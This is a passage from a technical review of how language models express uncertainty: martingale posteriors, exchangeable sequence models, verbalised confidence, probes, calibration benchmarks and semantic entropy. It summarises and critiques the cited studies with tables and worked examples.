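Kim and colleagues claim, citing the law of total expectation, that seeding changes how quickly the predictions settle but not where they settle on average. If a forecaster's next few outcomes occur with the probabilities the forecaster gives them, then averaging its later forecasts over those outcomes gives the forecast it made before any of them. Seeds drawn this way would not change where the predictions settle on average.

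However, the model generates the seeds from the short prompt, which asks for one letter, and the rest of the run from the long prompt, which asks for 100. The law applies only if both prompts give the same probabilities. Suppose a forecaster using Laplace's rule starts at 0.5, and someone supplies five seed tosses from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. On average 4.5 of the seeds are heads, so the forecast after seeding averages 5.5/7, or about 0.79. Later simulated tosses don't change that average, so the average limit is also about 0.79 instead of 0.5.

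The accuracy figures suggest that something similar happened to Llama. Accuracy depends on which option has the highest average probability at the end. If seeding did not change that average, accuracy would change only through simulation noise, but it rose by 28 percentage points on CommonsenseQA, 18 on AI2-ARC and 15 on TinyMMLU. For the larger OLMo-3.1-32B, it rose from 56.0% to 75.2% on CommonsenseQA. The early drift cannot explain such large increases, because the first five answers are a small part of a run of 100. The simplest explanation is that the long prompt by itself leads to worse answers, and that the seeds carry over the answers the model gives when asked directly.

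A model's average prediction also changes when its own earlier answers are in the context. *B-score* (2025) compared asking a question in separate calls with asking it repeatedly in one conversation. In separate calls, GPT-4o and other models often favored a single answer. With their earlier answers in the context, they spread their answers more widely, and almost uniformly on questions that asked for a random choice.

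Using the same prompt for the seeds and the run would not solve the problem entirely, because the seeds are drawn independently of one another, while a forecaster that learns from each outcome would not generate its own first five outcomes independently. Under Laplace's rule, drawing five independent seeds with the correct starting probability of 0.5 keeps the average limit at 0.5 but reduces the variance of the limit from 0.083 to 0.054. Independent seeds contain long streaks less often than the forecaster's own simulations would, so more of the runs end near 0.5. A researcher who measured epistemic uncertainty from these runs would underestimate its variance by about a third.

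These problems weaken the case for calling the settled forecast the model's "true" belief. Without seeds, the predictions also settle, but on forecasts that pick the correct answer on CommonsenseQA only half the time, whereas the same model gets 78% right when asked once.

### What the limit means for a factual question

More tosses of a coin would reduce a forecaster's uncertainty about its bias. But a factual question has one correct answer, and asking it again produces no new evidence, so the meaning of the limit depends on how the model interprets the list of answers.

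Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 0.7 on the first line. It could treat the lines as independent draws from its own fixed probabilities. It could treat each line as another report of the correct answer, in which case every later line must repeat the first. Or it could treat the lines as different people's choices and be unsure how many of them would choose B. The third row of the table uses the formula from the first section with a = 7 and b = 3.

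| How the model treats the list | Probability of B twice in a row | Where long runs settle for B | Variance of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws from fixed probabilities | 0.49 | Always 0.7 | 0 |
| Reports of one correct answer | 0.70 | 1 in 70% of runs, 0 in the rest | 0.21 |
| Choices of different people | 0.51 | Spread around 0.7 | 0.019 |

All three are exchangeable, none drifts, and the average limit is 0.7 in each case, so tests of that average, such as the accuracy and calibration results above, cannot distinguish them. They differ in how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. For a question with one correct answer, the second interpretation is natural because the model's doubt is entirely about a fixed fact.

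Kim and colleagues prompt the model to draw each answer independently and ignore its earlier ones. A model that did this perfectly would never drift, and all its long runs would settle on the same probabilities, which researchers could have read from the first line. The runs would show no epistemic uncertainty even if the model didn't know the answer. If a real model's runs differ, either its earlier answers influenced it despite the instructions or the runs were short. This may be why the evaluation uses only the average of the martingale posterior and not its spread, which Falck and colleagues wanted to use to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

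Another approach deliberately uses the dependence between answers. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adapts a method that shows a model its earlier answers and measures the mutual information between answers, or how much one answer helps to predict another. The method treats a high value as epistemic uncertainty and a low value as a sign that the answer is probably correct. In the table, the mutual information between the first two answers is 0.61 nats for reports of one correct answer and zero for independent draws, even though the first answer has a 30% chance of being wrong in both cases. The method therefore depends on the model treating its earlier answers as evidence, which the martingale prompt tells it not to do.

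### Sequence models trained to be exchangeable

A researcher who can train a model from scratch can use only sequences whose order carries no information. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) studies how well such training works. The paper applies exchangeability to whole observations, such as a patient's answer to one survey question, rather than to tokens. The answers might be exchangeable even though the words within each answer are not. A model trained on many such surveys could simulate a patient's remaining answers, and the variation between simulations would show the model's uncertainty about the patient's condition.

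Their experiments used a simpler problem with a known solution. Each sequence had its own hidden coefficients, and every observation paired an input x with an output y that depended on x through those coefficients, plus noise. Starting from a version of GPT-2 with 9 million parameters, they compared several ways of making the predictions more exchangeable:

- They shuffled the observations in the training sequences, so that the network would learn to make the same prediction for any order.
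- They added a penalty for any difference between the network's prediction for the next observation and its average prediction for the one after. This is close to the self-consistency loss that Kim and colleagues later used.
- They built an "Exchangeable Transformer" with only 0.2 million parameters. It has no position encoding, and it puts each input and its output into a single token.

The Exchangeable Transformer did far better than the others. It stayed accurate on sequences much longer than those it was trained on, and the results of its simulated runs came closest to the exact posterior. Removing only the position encoding from GPT-2 also helped considerably.

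But the design did not make up for short training sequences. With one input variable, the divergence from the exact posterior was 10.7 after training on sequences of two observations and 0.08 after training on sequences of eight. With eight input variables, it was 6.2 after training on sequences of eight and 0.5 after training on sequences of 32. A network trained only on sequences too short to estimate the hidden coefficients well has little chance to learn how its uncertainty should shrink as data accumulates.

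### The costs of ignoring order

In *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, Namkoong and other colleagues trained networks on synthetic data and found that simulating long runs led to better decisions than using single predictions. When a network had to choose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs, long runs reduced the losses from bad choices by up to 60%. When it had to choose which data to collect next, it needed nearly ten times less data to reach the same accuracy.

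The paper then tests a design that several earlier studies had used to enforce exchangeability. The model processes each observed item using all the others, instead of only the earlier ones as an ordinary language model does, so their order cannot affect the prediction. This still does not guarantee the martingale property.

Simulating with the alternative design also takes more computation. An ordinary network can reuse its work on earlier items, but here each new item changes the representation of all the others, so the network has to start again at every step. Doubling the length of a run multiplies the computation by about eight, compared with four for the ordinary design. Despite the extra computation, the alternative design was only about as accurate as the ordinary one on sequences no longer than those in training. On longer sequences the ordinary design did about 10% better, and it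 also learned from up to 20% less data.

The success of the Exchangeable Transformer is consistent with this, because that network also processes each observation using only that observation and earlier ones. Its advantage over GPT-2 probably came from dropping the position encoding and pairing inputs with outputs, not from making order strictly irrelevant.

Making a model ignore the order of the data does not guarantee that its predictions for different numbers of trials are consistent. For coin tosses, the probability of any two-toss sequence must equal the sum of the probabilities of that sequence followed by heads and that sequence followed by tails. *Flow Matching Neural Processes* (2025) describes a network that ignores order by design but is not guaranteed to meet this condition. Training encourages consistency because all the training examples come from consistent processes.

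Attempts to repair a forecaster by averaging face the same difficulty. Averaging the probability of a whole sequence over all its orderings gives an exchangeable forecast for that number of trials. *Incremental Transformer Neural Processes* (2026) uses this to split a model's divergence from an exchangeable target into the averaged forecast's divergence from that target and an "exchangeability gap", which is zero only if the model was already exchangeable.

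Averaging over orderings makes the forecast for each number of trials exchangeable, but forecasts for different numbers of trials can contradict each other. For the forecaster who expects alternation, averaging over all orderings of three tosses gives HHT, HTH and THH a probability of 0.16 each and leaves HHH at 0.02. The probability that the first two tosses are both heads is then 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.18, but averaging over the orderings of only two tosses leaves it at 0.10. Anyone who uses this method therefore has to fix the number of trials in advance. The number of orderings also grows so fast that only a small sample of them could ever be used for the 50 simulated patients in the headache trial.

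*TabMGP* (2025) applies predictive resampling to an existing network, TabPFN, which predicts a missing column in a table from the other rows. TabPFN ignores the order of the rows. It was trained on data from a very wide range of artificial statistical problems so that its predictions would approximate Bayesian ones. To simulate a new row, the method picks the inputs at random from the rows already in the table, draws the output from TabPFN's predicted distribution, and adds the completed row to the table. The paper argues that TabPFN suits this use better than a general transformer trained to predict text, which is sensitive to order and wasn't trained on Bayesian problems.

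Shuffled training and order-blind designs are harder to apply to language, where meaning depends on word order. A compromise would be to shuffle whole examples in a prompt and leave the text within each one intact. Chlon and colleagues tried something close to this when they restarted Qwen's position numbers with every example, which made its predictions slightly worse. Training on shuffled examples might avoid that problem. But a model trained to ignore the order of all repeated trials would miss real changes, such as a coin whose bias shifts halfway through or a drug that becomes less effective over time. Its training would therefore have to include both sequences where order matters and sequences where it doesn't, with enough information in the prompt to tell them apart.

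## Can a model state how confident it is?

General language models do not reliably predict repeated trials exchangeably, so most users who want a probability get it from a single answer. They can read the probability of the answer's tokens, ask the model whether the answer is true, or ask it to state its confidence as a number. Researchers who can see the model's internal activations can also train a probe, a small separate predictor, to estimate whether the answer is correct. These four methods often give different numbers for the same answer, partly because they give the probabilities of different events.

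### Four numbers for one answer

The token probability of a reply is the chance that the model writes that exact text, so it is lower when there are several ways to say the same thing. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia replies "Canberra" with probability 0.5, "It is Canberra" with probability 0.3 and "Sydney" with probability 0.2. The reply "Canberra" has a token probability of 0.5, although the model would name Canberra 80% of the time. Semantic entropy, covered in the next section, avoids this problem by grouping replies with the same meaning.

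An answer's probability also tends to fall as the answer gets longer. If an answer has twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, its total probability is about 0.36. Many researchers instead use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which here is 0.95. This removes the penalty for length, but the result is no longer the probability of any event. Multiple-choice tests mostly avoid both problems because the answer is a single letter.

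The second method, P(True), needs another call to the model. The prompt contains the question, a proposed answer, and a request to judge whether the answer is true. If the model assigns probability 0.72 to "True" and 0.08 to "False", rescaling the two to sum to 1 gives a confidence of 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90.

With verbalised confidence, the model states its confidence as a number, such as "90%". Some prompts instead ask for a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high", which researchers convert to a number.

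A probe is usually a weighted sum of the model's activations. Researchers fit the weights using many answers already marked right or wrong. A probe can use activations from after the model answers or from before, when the model has processed only the question. The second kind, often called P(IK) for "I know", estimates whether the model will answer correctly.

| Method | Access needed | Event the number refers to |
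|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | The model writes this answer in these words |
| P(True) | Token probabilities and a second call | The proposed answer is correct, in the model's judgment |
| Verbalised confidence | Text only | Whatever the prompt asks about, normally that the answer is correct |
| Probe | Activations and a set of marked answers | Whatever the marks record |

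None of these numbers separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, just as a forecast of 1/2 for the next toss does not show whether the forecaster knows the coin's bias. To find out, we would have to ask about the bias itself. The distinction matters less for factual questions, which most of the tests below use.

### The first results

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced P(True) and P(IK) in 2022, and found that larger models were better calibrated on factual questions. In the same year, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans fine-tuned a model to state its probability of being correct, and the stated probabilities matched its accuracy well. Katherine Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that instruction-tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Miao Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that stated confidence was often too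 high, though less so in more capable models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports that Xiong's group suspected the models were imitating the way people express certainty.

Later comparisons have not consistently supported Tian's ranking. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 methods on 11 models, including GPT-4o and open models with up to 123 billion parameters. The table shows results for five of the methods, averaged over the models, on science questions (SciQ) and on questions that often concern little-known subjects (PopQA). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

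| Method | Calibration error, SciQ | Calibration error, PopQA | AUROC, PopQA | Sensitivity, SciQ | Sensitivity, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Probe that reads the answer | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Probe that reads only the question | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

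Here verbalised confidence was worse calibrated than token probability on both sets of questions. The probes had an advantage because Xia and colleagues trained them on questions from the same collections, which fitted them to how often the models get such questions right.

The last two columns show whether confidence changes when the answer does. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and measured how much more the confidence differed between the largest and smallest groups than within the largest. Verbalised confidence hardly changed, even though answers with different meanings can seldom all be correct. The probe that takes only the question as input gives the same confidence whatever the answer, yet it had some of the lowest calibration errors.

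A simulation in the same paper shows how this is possible. A forecaster that is given each question's difficulty, but not the answer, has a calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. A method can therefore do well on the usual measures and still be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question.

Xia and colleagues also tried ten versions of the instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". On SciQ, the standard deviation across versions was about 0.06 for token probability, 0.05 for P(True) and 0.01 for verbalised confidence. The test left the question unchanged and compared only prompts that produced answers with the same meaning, so it is weak evidence about larger changes in wording. Verbalised confidence is also often nearly the same number every time, which makes the test easy to pass.

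### The effect of instruction tuning

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They used exam questions from MMLU with four options each, and obtained a confidence for every option, including the wrong ones. They also ran the tuned models with and without the chat format, which marks the user's and the model's turns. These are the calibration errors, averaged over the six models:

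| Method | Base model | Tuned, no chat format | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Tuning made calibration worse for every method, while the chat format added comparatively little to the error. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mention two explanations from earlier work. Jixuan Leng and colleagues found that reward models, which score answers during training, tend to give higher scores to confident answers even when they are wrong. Jiancong Xiao and colleagues argue that training on human preferences concentrates a model's probability on one favored answer.

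Neither explanation accounts for the whole problem. The base models' token probabilities were close to calibrated, but their stated percentages were already far off. This could be because base models imitate the human writing they learn from. They are also poor at following instructions, so some of their percentages may mean very little.

The rows of the table are not fully comparable. The token probabilities of the four letters must add up to 100%, but the other methods judged each option in a separate prompt, so their confidences did not have to. With the answer in the model's own turn, the four confidences added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method. The average confidence was therefore 50% to 79%, although only one option in four is correct. That gap alone produces a calibration error of at least 0.25 to 0.54. In ordinary use, a model rates only the answer it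 chose, which is right far more often than one time in four, so the error should be smaller.

### Confidence in its own answers

In a further experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues varied who appeared to have given the answer. In one version, the answer was in the model's turn, and the user then asked how confident the model was. In the other, the user's message contained both the question and the answer. When the answer appeared to be the model's own, confidence was higher by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for stated phrases. Calibration error was also higher, by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively.

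The size of the effect varied widely. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points in Qwen3-30B. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points for the three methods. The six open models also showed it on math problems, questions about common misconceptions and exam questions without listed options.

This is the opposite of what sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would produce. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models treat having given an answer as a sign that it is right. That inference would be sensible if the model had chosen the answer itself. A model that gets 75% of questions right should on average give 75% confidence to the answers it chose and 25% to options picked at random. But in the multiple-choice experiment the researchers put all four options in the model's turn, including ones it would never have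 chosen, so the inference was bound to mislead it. The experiment may therefore overstate models' overconfidence in answers they actually chose.

The prompts for percentages also differed slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. Even so, the remedy the paper recommends takes almost no effort, since a user can copy the model's answer into a new message and ask for a confidence level there.

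### Confidence in whatever the prompt suggests

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) proposes a different explanation, that a model with little knowledge of a subject is easily swayed by whatever claim the prompt contains. For example, a model that has no idea who Kang Ji-hwan is might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

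To test this, they had Qwen3-8B produce ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions and judge each candidate separately using P(True). If the model is more suggestible when it knows less, the ten confidences should have a higher total on the questions it gets wrong. The mean and median totals were higher on those questions. But for some of them the total was close to zero, so the model had correctly rejected every candidate.

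DINCO divides the confidence in an answer by the total confidence in the answer and its alternatives whenever that total exceeds one. For example, if a model gives 0.6 confidence to each of two birth years for the same person, each is corrected to 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. Including other plausible years would lower it further. A separate small model checks which alternatives contradict the answer and which repeat one another. Without this check, Qwen3-8B's calibration error rose from 0.171 to 0.358, which is worse than with no correction. DINCO then averages the corrected confidence with the share of repeated samples that agree with the answer.

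| Calibration error | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.240 | 0.547 | 0.409 |
| Token probability | 0.149 | 0.263 | 0.098 |
| P(True) divided by the total | 0.171 | 0.164 | 0.105 |
| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.089 | 0.088 |

SimpleQA consists of short factual questions that its makers chose because they are hard for strong models. The correction helps most on SimpleQA because it can only lower confidence, so it wouldn't help a model that is too cautious. It doesn't always beat token probability. For GPT-4.1, token probability had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.73 for the corrected P(True) and 0.79 for DINCO.

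The model has to judge the alternatives in separate prompts. If it lists several guesses with percentages in one response, it can make them add up to 100 by arithmetic, which hides the inconsistency the method is meant to measure. GPT-4.1's calibration error was 0.338 when it listed its guesses in one response.

A model could become more confident in an answer because it is suggestible or because it trusts its own answers. In the experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, confidence in the four options still totaled between 135% and 243% when the options came from the user, as suggestibility would predict. The totals rose further when the same options appeared in the model's own turn, which suggestibility alone does not explain.

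### Signals inside the model

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified a small set of components in instruction-tuned models that raise the stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct. Intervening on only the ten most influential components greatly improved calibration, so these components help cause the overconfidence. The paper does not claim that they are the whole mechanism behind stated confidence.

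*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, and that the spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones considerably better than their stated confidence does. It cites Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that a model's activations represent calibration and stated confidence along perpendicular directions. These findings suggest that models contain information about whether they are right but make little use of it when they state their confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also concludes that calibration training sharpens a signal the pretrained model already has.

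A probe can use this information directly. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on models that compare two responses and decide which is better. Companies use such judges to rank models and to provide feedback during training. The judge writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict. The probe reads the activations at the last token and estimates the probability that the verdict is correct. It is trained to minimize the Brier score of that estimate. The study used about 23,000 comparisons from the PPE data set. Some have an objectively correct answer, but for others the "correct" verdict is the response that a person preferred, so the probe estimates how likely the judge is to agree with people.

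The table gives calibration errors for Llama 70B. The first two tests resemble the training data, and the other two come from different collections.

| Test | Verbalised confidence | Agreement among ten verdicts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| PPE, human preference | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

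The probe was clearly best on three of the tests and used about a tenth of the computation needed to sample ten verdicts. On RewardBench it did worse than asking the judge how confident it was. The difference was much larger for a fine-tuned judge with 8 billion parameters, whose stated confidence had an error of 0.007, compared with 0.190 for the probe.

Radharapu and colleagues explain that RewardBench is easier. The judges are usually right on it, so consistently stating high confidence happens to match their accuracy, while the probe's estimates stay conservative. The probe may have learned how often judges are right on harder comparisons and applied that rate to these easier ones. Anyone who uses a probe on a new kind of question therefore needs some labeled answers to such questions to check it.

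The prompts also told the judges to express their uncertainty in words before the verdict, so the probes could detect hedging in the text. The probes' success therefore does not come only from knowledge that the judges failed to express.

### Frontier models

Much of the evidence so far comes from small open models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found more mixed results. It used 200 new four-option questions, kept private so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter were spatial puzzles, a quarter were calculations, and a quarter asked for specific words from well-known books. The rest asked about things meant to be unknowable, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model chose an option and stated the probability that its choice was right.

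A model that guesses at random and always gives 25% as its confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. Even a model that is right 60% of the time scores about that badly, 0.36, if it always gives 95% confidence.

The paper stresses that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. That claim rests on a reported tie, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy is more informative. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, so overconfidence is not universal. On the "unknowable" questions, the strong models tended to state 25% confidence but were right much more often, so the questions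 or their options must have contained some clues.

A single human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. One person is a weak basis for comparing models with people. The reported accuracy is also inconsistent, at 70.5% overall but an average of 66% across the four equally large categories.

Forecasting tests avoid the risk that a model has memorized the answers. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) uses KalshiBench to test five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all about events settled after the models' training data ended. Nel prompted each model for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability of "yes". Nel reports calibration errors from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, and concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

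The paper's figures cast doubt on this conclusion, because several models seem to have stated their confidence in the answer they chose instead of in "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50 only once in 300 questions. If the other 299 numbers had been its confidence in "yes", nearly all its answers would have been "yes", and about 40% of them would have been right, since 40% of the correct answers were "yes". In fact 65% of its yes-or-no answers were right. When it answered "no" and wrote 95, the 95 was probably its confidence in "no", but the scoring treated it as a 95% forecast of "yes". This would also explain why the paper gives GPT-5.2 an "accuracy" of 34% on its most confident forecasts in one place and an error rate of 28% in another.

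A comparison that largely avoids the confusion is between a model's average confidence in whichever side it favored and its accuracy.

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% |

All five still look overconfident, by about 4 to 16 points. With 300 questions, chance can shift the measured accuracy by about 5 points in either direction, which could explain Claude's gap. Claude's numbers covered the whole range from 0 to 100, as expected if it followed the instruction. Its Brier score of 0.227 is only slightly better than the 0.24 that a forecaster would get by saying 40% every time.

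### Reasoning, numbers and words

KalshiBench compares models from different companies, so it could not isolate the effect of reasoning even if its scoring were sound. Unlike KalshiBench, tests that vary the reasoning effort of a single model suggest that reasoning helps. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 with low effort to 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. Some of this gain may come from more accurate answers. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) measured calibration separately from accuracy, comparing GPT-5 with almost no reasoning and with its default of about 1,000 extra tokens per question. Reasoning improved the calibration of both its numerical confidence and its hedging words, such as "probably" and "might".

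Tao and colleagues also compared numbers with words on SimpleQA. Without special instructions, most models' hedging carried little information about whether they were right. A prompt that told them to hedge when unsure had very different effects on two of the stronger models:

| | Claude Sonnet 4, calibration error | Claude Sonnet 4, AUROC | GPT-5, calibration error | GPT-5, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
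| Words, no instruction | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Words, told to hedge | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Stated number | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.72 |

Claude Sonnet 4's hedging words were a far better guide to whether its answers were right than its stated numbers, which did not separate right answers from wrong ones at all. For GPT-5, the numbers were better, and the instruction to hedge made almost no difference. The better format depends on the model, so users need to test it on the one they are using.

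To score the words, the researchers paid people to rate hedged sentences from 0 to 100 and trained a small network to predict the ratings. They discarded about three quarters of the 50,000 ratings, keeping only those close to the average for the confidence level the sentence was meant to express, so ordinary readers will disagree more than the remaining ratings suggest. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that one reader could take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% and another 70%, so even well-calibrated wording may leave readers with quite different probabilities.

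## What does the spread of repeated answers show?

A user can also estimate a model's confidence without asking for it, by sending the same question in several separate calls and comparing the answers. This works with any model that returns text, including commercial models that don't disclose their token probabilities.

### From ten answers to one number

Suppose ten calls asking for the capital of Australia return "Canberra" four times, "It is Canberra" twice, "Sydney" three times and "Melbourne" once. Putting answers with the same meaning together leaves three groups, of six, three and one. The majority share is the size of the largest group, here 60%. Semantic entropy takes all the groups into account:

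H = −Σ p_c × ln p_c,

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. For the three groups this gives 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats. Treating the two wordings of "Canberra" as different answers would raise it to 1.28. The majority share would still be 60% if the other four answers all said "Sydney", but the entropy would fall to 0.67.

Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers agree, and with n answers it can't exceed the logarithm of n, so scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) uses five answers and logarithms to base 2, so its scores run from 0 to 2.32 bits. With ten answers, the maximum would be 3.32 bits.

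The answers are independent draws, so the standard error of a share p is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a share of 60%, that is about 15 percentage points with ten draws and 5 with a hundred. Ten draws are enough to distinguish a model that nearly always gives the same answer from one that gives many different answers, but not to reliably distinguish a share of 60% from one of 75%.

Small samples also make a model look more certain than it is. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more frequent answer in the sample makes up 62% of ten draws on average, and 54% of a hundred. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time, about a third of five-draw samples will contain only that answer, so their measured entropy will be zero.

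Temperature changes the distribution the answers are sampled from. If three one-token answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The expected majority share rises and the entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.59, although the model has no more information than before. The shares estimate the model's own probabilities only at temperature 1, and only if the sampling program doesn't exclude unlikely tokens.

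### Where semantic entropy comes from

The measure comes from *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which groups two answers together if each implies the other, given the question. A small language model trained to recognize such implications makes this judgment. On 300 hand-labeled cases, it was right about 93% of the time for trivia questions (TriviaQA) and 96% for questions about a passage of text (CoQA).

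They sampled ten answers per question from OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the answers had 3.9 different meanings on average when the model got the question wrong, and 1.9 when it got it right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for counting the meanings. On CoQA the figures were 0.77 and 0.66. A temperature of 0.5 separated right from wrong answers best, because higher temperatures made the answers less accurate and lower ones made them too uniform.

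Kuhn and colleagues added up the token probabilities of the answers in each group instead of counting the answers. As written, their formula weights every group equally, so the result isn't the entropy. For two groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 1.20 instead of 0.33. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) weights the groups by their probabilities. It also introduces the simpler version used in the Canberra example, which needs only the counts and did about as well.

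Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions with one-sentence answers. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a probe. The researchers claim only that the method detects confabulations, meaning wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one call to the next. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes another. If a model has learned a common misconception, its answers may agree and still be wrong.

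Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can differ by covering different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They then computed the entropy of these answers and the original claim, which identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

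### Errors in grouping

The measured spread depends on which answers count as having the same meaning. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave the date, 1 October 1998, and others only the year. The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a probable confabulation. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes the general problem. "In the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century", but not the other way round, so a test that requires each answer to imply the other puts them in separate groups. If ten answers are split evenly between the two, the semantic entropy is 0.69, even though no answer contradicts another.

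For computer code, the way answers are grouped can matter a lot. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* grouped programs by symbolic execution, which looks for an input on which two programs would behave differently. On easy problems, the correlation between GPT-3.5's semantic entropy and the share of tests its program passed was −0.56. With the original method, designed for ordinary text, the correlation was −0.04. Counting the programs in each group without using their token probabilities gave −0.51, so nearly all the useful information came from the grouping.

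### Cheaper measures on newer models

Several answers take several times as much compute as one, so the method is worth using only if it beats measures that need a single answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 measures on GPT-4.1 and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each of its 539 questions has three versions: one with a single right answer, one that accepts any of several right answers, and one that leaves out a detail the model would need to ask for.

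Their score measures how much accuracy improves as a user discards the answers with the highest uncertainty. It is 0 if this works no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 if the user discards every wrong answer before any right one. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
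| Probability of a single answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Entropy of sampled answers, no grouping | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 |
| Entropy, no grouping, adjusted for length | 0.561 | 0.371 | 0.400 |
| Number of different meanings | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Semantic entropy did hardly better than the probability of a single answer, and grouping by meaning added almost nothing. This conflicts less with the 2024 result than it seems to. Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with the length-adjusted version of ordinary entropy, which also did worse here. They also asked for full sentences, which can be worded in more ways, so grouping had more to correct.

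Verbalised confidence did slightly better than semantic entropy when there was one right answer, and it tended to improve with model size. Farquhar and colleagues had noticed the same tendency in P(True). Goloburda and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 but used the stronger GPT-5 to mark the answers, so verbalised confidence may have a larger lead on the best models. But when several answers were right, verbalised confidence lost more than half its score, while semantic entropy lost about a quarter.

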